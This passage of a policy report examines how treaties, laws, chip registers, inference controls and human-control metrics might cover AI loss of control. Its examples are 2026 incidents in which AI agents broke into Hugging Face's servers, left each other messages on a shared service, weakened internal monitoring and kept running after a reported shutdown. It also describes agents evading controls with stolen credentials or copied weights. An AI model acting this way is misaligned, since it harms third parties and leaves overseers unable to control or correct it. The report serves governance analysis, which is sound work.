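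Obligations on chips and data centres are a much weaker limit on break-ins. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's hardest simulated network cost only $168, and a single agent running Mythos 5 was behind the most serious case in the institute's July tests. A cluster below the regulatory threshold could run such an agent if its owner had the weights. Only the developers and perhaps a few partners should have the weights of the most capable closed models, so securing those weights limits break-ins in a way the chip register cannot.

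### What inspectors can see at a compliant site

A site can comply with every duty in the draft and still run an agent with excessive access. Inspectors would know how many chips were there and how much power they drew. They could also distinguish training from inference, because training with the methods of 2025 needs chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. Low-bandwidth cables between the chips would therefore allow an operator to run models but not to train large ones. Inspectors would not learn from any of this whether an agent held an administrator's password or could reach the open internet.

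If the draft had been in force in July, OpenAI could have accurately declared the site where it ran ExploitGym and listed the work as inference by an existing model. The attack on Hugging Face would not have changed either entry. Network measurements might have given a sign of the attack, since AISI's security staff discovered the misconduct in their own tests through unusual data transfers. But Scher and colleagues propose measuring traffic mainly to detect training, and a break-in may add very little to the traffic of a data centre that serves millions of customers.

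Belfield describes a lighter form of monitoring in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is running. Belfield would also limit any inspections to the largest clusters, and perhaps to checking that nobody had tampered with the monitoring hardware on randomly chosen racks. These restrictions protect trade secrets and make the system easier for governments to accept, but they also prevent inspectors from learning most of what they would need to know about an agent's access.

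The number of chips at a site is therefore a poor measure of the danger from any one system there. A company that serves a chat assistant to the public may use 100,000 chips, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have needed 100. Some of the sites that worry governments most would also receive less scrutiny, because the draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security. It would compensate with more automated checks, but these have the same difficulty detecting permissions.

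### Rules for running models

An agreement could fill some of these gaps by placing duties on inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined three regimes built around compute thresholds: the EU's AI Act, the American executive order that Trump revoked, and Britain's emerging code, which has no statutory force. It found that none attaches a duty to inference, which is too strong for the EU, where incident reports also cover models in use. But even there, an operator takes on no new duty by running ten times as many agents.

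Ansari listed 20 mechanisms that could work while a model is running. Six monitor what the model does, seven help outsiders verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven restrict the model. Ansari reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that commercial products already provide a basis for 15 of the mechanisms. Providers count the tokens in each request, identify the account holder, cap each customer's use, restrict agents' tools and can suspend an account.

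Two other mechanisms might be ready in two or three years. One uses secure hardware to certify which model and code produced a result, so an inspector could check an operator's list of workloads without reading customers' requests. Two more need longer research. For example, mathematically proving that a particular model produced a particular output still takes far too much computation for frontier models. Ansari rated measuring each request's energy use as speculative, which is discouraging for any plan to identify dangerous agents from electricity meters, because that would need even finer detail.

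A product can exist and still fail against somebody determined to defeat it, so Ansari rated every mechanism against developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune models, each with low, medium or high resources. Against users with few resources, 13 of the 20 mechanisms were rated adequate. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, none was rated adequate and 17 were rated inadequate, mainly because such a deployer can run models on its own hardware, outside the platforms that do the monitoring. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

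Ansari considers only human opponents, but for loss of control the relevant opponent is the agent. An agent using stolen credentials would look like a legitimate customer to a system that checks accounts. An agent that copied its weights to other hardware would be in the same position as a deployer outside the platform. The mechanisms would probably work better against an agent that stayed on its provider's platform, because limits on use and tools apply no matter who gives the instructions.

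Commercial controls can also miss a developer's internal use, because they operate where a customer's request enters the provider's system. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents were taking a test inside the company, without its commercial filters. Treaty duties on inference would have covered the agents only if those duties also applied to a developer's own use. An outside body would have to check that the controls were on, since the company would be both the deployer and the owner of the controls.

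A simple rule could require operators to declare any group of agents that uses more than a set number of chips on one task. A threshold of 1,000 chips would probably have covered the Navier-Stokes run, though not on the lowest estimates, and would very likely have missed the agents in the July tests. A threshold of 50 might have included them, but it would also cover a great deal of ordinary business. Inspectors would then need to look at what agents were doing, and Ansari points out that checking individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

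Even so, inference may be the only stage that many countries can regulate. Most have no large training sites, but they do have companies and public bodies that run models or buy access to them. Their governments could require any provider that wants to sell there to cap use and maintain a working suspension mechanism.

### Acting before a dangerous model exists

Scher and colleagues would accept much of this looseness because their rules are meant to take effect before a dangerous model exists. Sixteen undeclared chips are a minor concern if nobody has anything dangerous to run on them. This is a good argument for using chip rules against strict loss of control, but the rules, like the cap on training, do nothing about deviations by models already in use.

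The argument also depends on an August 2025 judgement that existing models could not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. That judgement looks weaker now that METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI.

If existing models can speed up research into their successors, inspectors at declared sites would have to check what agents were working on as well as whether anyone was training a model. Scher and colleagues consider checking agents' work much harder, and warn that it becomes more difficult and expensive as models improve and may become impossible. If a government delays an agreement, inspectors would therefore have to rely on the harder check.

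The 16-chip threshold becomes less effective each year as better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, the threshold would have to drop to about five chips after one year, and to fewer than two after two years, to cover the same capability. After four years it would have to be a fifth of an H100, which is within the range of an ordinary personal computer, since MIRI puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer machines. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to stop these gains.

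### Chips in an emergency

A register of chips would be more useful once control had started to fail. Investigators would know which buildings could be running the system, who operated them and how much hardware was inside. Scher and colleagues add that chips concentrated in a few places are easier to watch and disable, though they are discussing a state that breaks the agreement. Concentration would also help against an AI agent that was still running on declared hardware.

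A second set of records might also have exposed the version of OpenAI's research model that kept running for six days after the reported shutdown. The draft would have required OpenAI to account for the total use of its chips, and inspectors comparing that total with the declared workloads might have noticed unexplained use. A register of chip locations alone would not have helped, because OpenAI already knew where its chips were.

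Inspectors who had to travel would often arrive too late. The draft suggests that verification teams should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers. Stationing an inspector at the site or building a remote switch into the chips could allow a faster response.

That switch is not yet available. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a competent state secretly cheating, and think that adding them to existing chips could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. They also expect current technology to contain flaws that would let a chip's owner bypass remote monitoring. An agent that is good at finding such flaws and has gained an owner's access might bypass a remote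 switch too. Belfield's certificate is safer in one respect, because the chips would stop or slow down without renewals, so no command would have to reach them.

The draft lets the coalition's governing council disable chips when inspectors cannot verify compliance, but an agent could attack another company from a site whose compliance nobody doubts. The council's positive decisions also require agreement between the United States and China, which might take longer than the attack. An additional clause could let the host government or the on-site inspectors order a temporary shutdown after a loss-of-control report.

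Switching off a whole site would interrupt every other customer there. A developer that understands its own systems can stop one model instead, as OpenAI eventually did. Shutting down the site is more valuable in a severe case, where the developer has lost track of its system or no longer trusts its own controls, and interrupting other customers is a small harm by comparison.

Both methods work only if the model is still where the records place it. Copying a 1,000 GB file takes a little over two hours on a connection of one gigabit a second. There is no public account of a frontier model doing this to escape, and in AISI's 2025 tests models could complete many of the steps separately but struggled with the hardest. In the trillion-parameter example, an escaped copy would need at least 13 H100s. At a large cloud provider, it would run on declared chips but look like any other customer's work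 unless the provider checked who was renting them. On a university laboratory's cluster, it might not appear in the register, and Scher and colleagues expect finding a site that small to be the hardest task for governments.

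## Would rules on developers and on AI-run research cover what the other objects miss?

Several of the failures behind the 2026 incidents lay in how companies operated, not in any chip, training run or model. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, and the company's inventory missed a version of a model that OpenAI believed it had shut down. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about an internet connection. An agreement could try to prevent such failures by regulating developers. It could also regulate the research that produces the next model, work that developers increasingly hand to AI agents.

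### Duties that follow the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses, because the danger arises from a company's activities taken together. Rules about models would not cover a developer that guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign state steals it, or one that fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Models can also be dangerous in combination, as when one company holds a highly capable agent without secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

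They use banking as a comparison. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law places many duties on the bank itself. By contrast, a medicine that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time.

Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold is about ten times the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Since the total includes experiments and failed runs, a developer could not avoid coverage by splitting its computing between a large teacher model and a small student. The spending test would also not discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities in their models, as a law triggered by finding such abilities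 might.

The duties could range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose among them. One of their examples is a regular report on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in models a company is training, storing or deploying. That duty would have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as soon as its training began, and nobody would have had to decide when the model became a product.

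Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework, also supports duties on the whole company. It would require developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk, engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review, and secure their entire development environment against internal and external threats. The last duty comes closest to addressing what went wrong in 2026, because OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a shared service that was part of its development environment.

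A spending trigger is a poor guide to which covered company is more dangerous. It also leaves out organisations that spend less but run capable models, probably including AISI, whose test agents targeted real people in July, and small firms running published weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread widely, rules on the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They worry less about companies dividing their spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious.

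### What present law reaches inside a developer

Kwon and Casper looked for three gaps in the laws and bills of 2025. A measure may not make clear whether it covers internal use, it may require developers to assess a system only at fixed times even though the system keeps changing, and regulators may not know which systems exist. The table gives their findings, with the status of each measure updated.

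| Measure | Status | Internal use | Reassessment | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Probably covered, but untested | When a change is "material", as the developer judges it | Description of safety processes; serious incidents; detailed report once a model is on the market |
| California, SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | Covered, with a review before "extensive" use | Summary every quarter; otherwise the developer's own criteria | Confidential summaries; incidents within 15 days |
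| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | Register of developers; confidential summaries; incidents within 72 hours |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill, introduced September 2025 | Developers must take part, but the ban applies only to release | Built around release | Code, training data and weights on request |

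The New York date is from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those are separate from the duties on frontier models.

Whether the EU AI Act covers AI that developers use internally depends on several definitions. The Act applies to an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover AI used to speed up commercial model development. The provision on general-purpose models refers only to placing them on the market, but an explanatory paragraph in the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system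 into service. Most models that staff use with tools would therefore count as placed on the market.

If regulators accept this reading, the detailed report on a model's abilities and tests should be due for internal models too. But Kwon and Casper also conclude that, for internal systems, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's processes. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, and until the Commission or a court settles the question, a developer can choose the reading that suits it.

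The statutes in California and New York are more direct. They require large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk from their own use of a model, including the risk that it gets round oversight. Developers must also review their assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively internally", but neither statute defines "extensively". If the word refers to the amount of use, a developer could count thousands of agents writing documentation as extensive use but not one agent with access to training code, even though the single agent may matter more for loss of control. A model under test, like those in the Hugging Face attack, might not count as in use at all.

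Quarterly summaries are the most frequent requirement in these laws, but they can still arrive too late. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools daily throughout February. By March it may have very different abilities, even though the company judged each change too small to report. In 2026, an OpenAI agent first tried to break out on 8 May, and the attack on Hugging Face began 64 days later, which is less than one reporting quarter. The summaries also don't have to include the underlying test results.

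Incident reporting does better on timing, but only after somebody recognises an incident. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the UN panel's brief on the OpenAI case as finding that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Even a 72-hour reporting deadline would have achieved little if it ran from when the engineers understood what they had seen.

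The lack of information is hardest to repair in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the federal bill with the very broad definition of loss of control. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code and weights, but officials would first have to know that the developer was covered. Its prohibition applies only when a system leaves "the custody of the developer". A company could therefore run a powerful internal system in breach of the bill for years without anyone outside the company finding out, unless an employee reported it. New York partly addresses this problem by making large developers register, though the register lists companies, not their internal systems. California legally protects certain employees who report risks, but New York's act does not.

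Legislators added several proposals in 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Illinois' SB 315 as a transparency bill, which Anthropic backed along with the California and New York measures. Two bills reached the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to have safety frameworks and would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers. Pistillo and colleagues still described both as proposals in November.

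Emergency powers fill a gap left by all the reporting duties, since a report doesn't stop an agent. But a minister can order a shutdown only if somebody has noticed the emergency. In July, OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until a week after it ended, so an order could at most have affected the later activity on the company's own systems.

California has gone further than Congress. On 9 September its governor signed SB 813, a law on independent organisations that verify AI safety, and on 16 November a state agency recommended requiring developers to report how far AI has automated their research. The federal government has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have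 signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord's commitments apply to the company as a whole, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, except that nobody can enforce them in court.

### Restricting the research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would regulate research directly, because better methods would otherwise undo its cap on training. It restricts four kinds of work:

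- training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose systems or greatly reduce the computing they need;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or just below the draft's thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- better designs for AI chips.

A division of the treaty's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to the division. They would prohibit anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for a particular task, would remain unrestricted.

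Governments have restricted knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment of its creation, even when a private company produced it. The courts have not settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the best-known case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also treated cryptography as a weapon under its export rules until 1996. Both precedents concern fairly well-defined subjects, whereas a more efficient way to train a language model may begin as an ordinary improvement in a laboratory's software.

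Scher and colleagues would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. They expect this to work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also confirm that permitted training runs used approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The first part of this plan becomes less effective as AI agents take over the research, because a project with few human researchers has few potential whistleblowers. Inspectors could read the records that agents leave, but searching them raises the same difficulty as monitoring any other inference.

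A research ban would have affected the 2026 incidents only indirectly. OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, and that training might have counted as a restricted method if it greatly increased the model's abilities. The training that OpenAI suspects caused the email scripts was a safety measure and would probably have remained legal. The restrictions matter more for delaying systems capable of strict loss of control.

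### Slowing down and letting outsiders in

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing limits how fast companies improve their models but, unlike a research ban, does not decide which methods they may study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in a September essay. The essay proposed embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

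Amodei's position had already shifted in June, when he called for mandatory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and for an agency that could block or withdraw models. The Decoder reports that he compared this with aviation, where an aircraft must pass inspection before it enters service. Such an inspection would come at release, which has the drawback that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Embedded evaluators would have permanent access like an employee's, so they would not have to wait for a release.

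That access would address a complaint Apollo Research (2026) made in May. It warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control, which would undermine the laws in Europe, California and New York. But access would not have been enough in the summer. OpenAI's own engineers saw the traffic in May, and its own staff advised on 27 June that the test need not stop. An outside evaluator with the same access might have judged the evidence differently, having no stake in finishing the test, but could only have recommended a halt.

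Rosenbacke and colleagues object that Anthropic borrowed the idea of embedded evaluators from bank supervision but left out what makes it work. A bank must pay its supervisor, so it can't stop paying one who disagrees with it. The supervisor can also escalate through known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and finally to freezing a product. The paper proposes that developers pay into a common fund, and that a supervisor who doesn't report to the chief executive have the power to stop a developer from starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. It concedes that supervisors may not use their powers, citing Switzerland's financial regulator, which never used its strongest power before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023.

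As written, the third item on the list would not have prevented the July attack. Nobody at OpenAI asked for permission to let the agents out, so a supervisor would have had no request to refuse. To prevent the attack, the supervisor would also have needed the power to halt a running test, and would have had to use it on 27 June.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that developers publish how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. A developer would say in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step. Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that checking could take longer than building. The company finished three internal models one to two months apart, while METR's study of the speed of its research took 11 weeks. METR was not reviewing a model, so the comparison is loose, but 11 weeks falls within the waiting period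 of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants.

A simpler duty in the same paper would require every agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date after which it stops unless somebody renews it. An expiry date might have automatically stopped the version of OpenAI's research model that the company overlooked.

### Measuring what people still control

Pistillo and colleagues want developers to report how much of the review and direction of research they have handed to AI agents. A federal standards centre would define the measures, and independent or government assessors would check the results. The last column of the table is inferred from the published accounts.

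| Measure | What the developer would do | Failure in 2026 that it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded flaws | Plant faults in agents' work and report the share that passes both AI monitors and people | Staff traced the June alert at OpenAI and let the test continue |
| Time to review and fix | Report the time from an action to a flag, from the flag to a review, and from the review to a remedy | OpenAI's training run of 20 September |
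| Reserved decisions | List the decisions that only people may take, and report every breach | Agents weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring |
| Seeded bad proposals | Report how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals from agents | In an Anthropic trial, people usually chose what their agent had been told to favour |
| Automation by task | Report how far agents lead each kind of task, and flag any line of research where they lead all of it | None known |
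| Discretionary resources | Report the computing power, training runs and test suites that agents can use without approval | None known |

Time to review and fix is the easiest to apply to a known case. On 20 September, 168 minutes passed between the agent's action and the end of the run, and nearly nine tenths of that time came after a person had started looking. A rule on who may stop a run, and how fast, might have ended the run two hours sooner, while a rule on how quickly monitors must raise an alarm would have had almost no effect.

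There are good precedents for testing reviewers with planted flaws. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the regulator already knows. Testing the people who review agents would be harder. If they caught all *n* planted flaws, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, so showing that they miss fewer than one in a hundred would take about 300 flaws. Anthropic's staff read 50 transcripts a week, so the test would take up all their reading for six weeks unless the company hired more reviewers.

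Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who suspect a test will look harder than usual, so the results would probably be too favourable. Apollo already tests the two companies' automated monitors in this way and would be an obvious candidate for the work that a reporting standard created, so its proposal deserves the same scrutiny as the companies' own.

The list of decisions reserved for humans may be the most useful item, because it takes little work to produce and would show where a company has set no limit. It could include large training runs, internal deployment and any loosening of agent monitoring. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. A separate report on automation by task would reveal any project that agents lead from start to finish, which a company-wide average would hide.

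### Secrets, hidden projects and the missing treaty

All these duties require developers to reveal information that competitors and foreign governments want. Kwon and Casper argue that banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals have solved similar problems with confidential reporting to regulators, although that took secure facilities and expert staff. AI companies have not yet accepted an equivalent. Anthropic's redactions made METR's assessment of its research harder to verify. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check on how much computing power the company devotes to safety was dropped midway through the study.

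Without such checks, regulators would depend on figures the companies produce about themselves. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring the underlying test data, fining companies in proportion to revenue, or barring a company from releasing products until its internal use complies. They also suggest replacing words like "extensively" with descriptions of what a system does, such as whether the organisation relies on the system's work or the system can reach sensitive infrastructure. A developer would still be the first to judge whether its system met the description. A limit on total inference would be easier to verify but would track the risk less well.

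Secrecy is a bigger problem between states. Scher and colleagues recall that under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving a former missile factory but could not go inside the site. Similar checks from the perimeter of a data centre would not show how a company's staff had handled an alert, or which decisions they had left to AI agents. A treaty on developers would need either foreign inspectors inside the companies or national regulators whose findings other governments trusted.

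Banking offers a model for national supervision under common rules. Supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on standards in the Basel Committee, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, but each country supervises its own banks. This would be harder for AI, because the project that most worries a rival country may belong to a government. A military programme may not publish its spending, and its own country's regulator may have no authority over it. The paper proposes that legislatures attach conditions to the budgets of such programmes, which could keep the contents of a decision record secret but not its existence. That could work where a legislature controls the money and is willing to use that control. It would not help with a project that another state concealed.

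No international instrument yet imposes duties of this kind on developers worldwide. The EU's rules reach companies outside the Union only through their activity in it. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their own draft does not exist. Amodei thinks the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely and that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

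On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement a day later called it the China-US AI Dialogue. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Neither announcement put a duty on any developer. To use the channel, a government would first have to learn of an incident from the company responsible, and in the United States the duty to report incidents so far comes from state law.
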